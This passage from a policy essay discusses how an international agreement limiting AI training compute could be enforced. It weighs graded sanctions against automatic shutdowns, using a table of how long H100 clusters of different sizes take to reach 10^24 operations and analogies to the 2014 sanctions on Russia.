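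The best reply is that advanced chips come from so few suppliers that the members would not need everyone's help. Even reluctant European governments kept renewing the sanctions on Russia. If the members agreed on restrictions before a crisis and made them start automatically, a government that wanted to stop them would have to argue for that openly. But this would help only if the members still preferred an agreement to a race.

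### Matching the response to the time available

The time it takes to cross the limit is a useful guide to how fast the response must be. An H100 running at half speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The number of days needed to reach 10²⁴ operations is 10²⁴ divided by the daily output of all the chips.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Response that could arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
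| 16 H100s | About 4 years | Questions, then gradual restrictions |
| 1,000 H100s | About 23 days | Immediate inspection, with power to stop the run |
| 10,000 H100s | A little over 2 days | Shutdown by inspectors already at the site |
| 100,000 H100s | Less than 6 hours | Approval before the run, or an automatic stop |

A graded response suits late declarations, poor records, small clusters and smuggling that inspectors discover early. It could also work against a slow build-up of chips for a future run, because the state would not yet have what it wanted. Larger runs need a safeguard already in place, such as monitoring at every big site or chips that stop working without a fresh licence. Secret data centres are harder still to restrain, because no automatic safeguard works on chips inspectors have never seen.

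Defenders of gradualism would warn against making every penalty fast and severe. An automatic system could shut down a hospital's computers because of a faulty meter, and a government that expected heavy punishment for a clerical error might hide the error or leave the agreement. Gradualists could accept an automatic pause and still want later penalties to rise in steps. The pause would keep the training run from finishing while inspectors checked the evidence, and a company that had made an honest mistake could restart within days.

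A slow penalty could deter a fast breach if the state fears it in advance, which is also the main argument for the 2014 sanctions. But the threat would have to work before the training run began, because a state that has finished training a forbidden model already has what it wanted. In September 2014, by contrast, Russia could still decide not to attack Mariupol.
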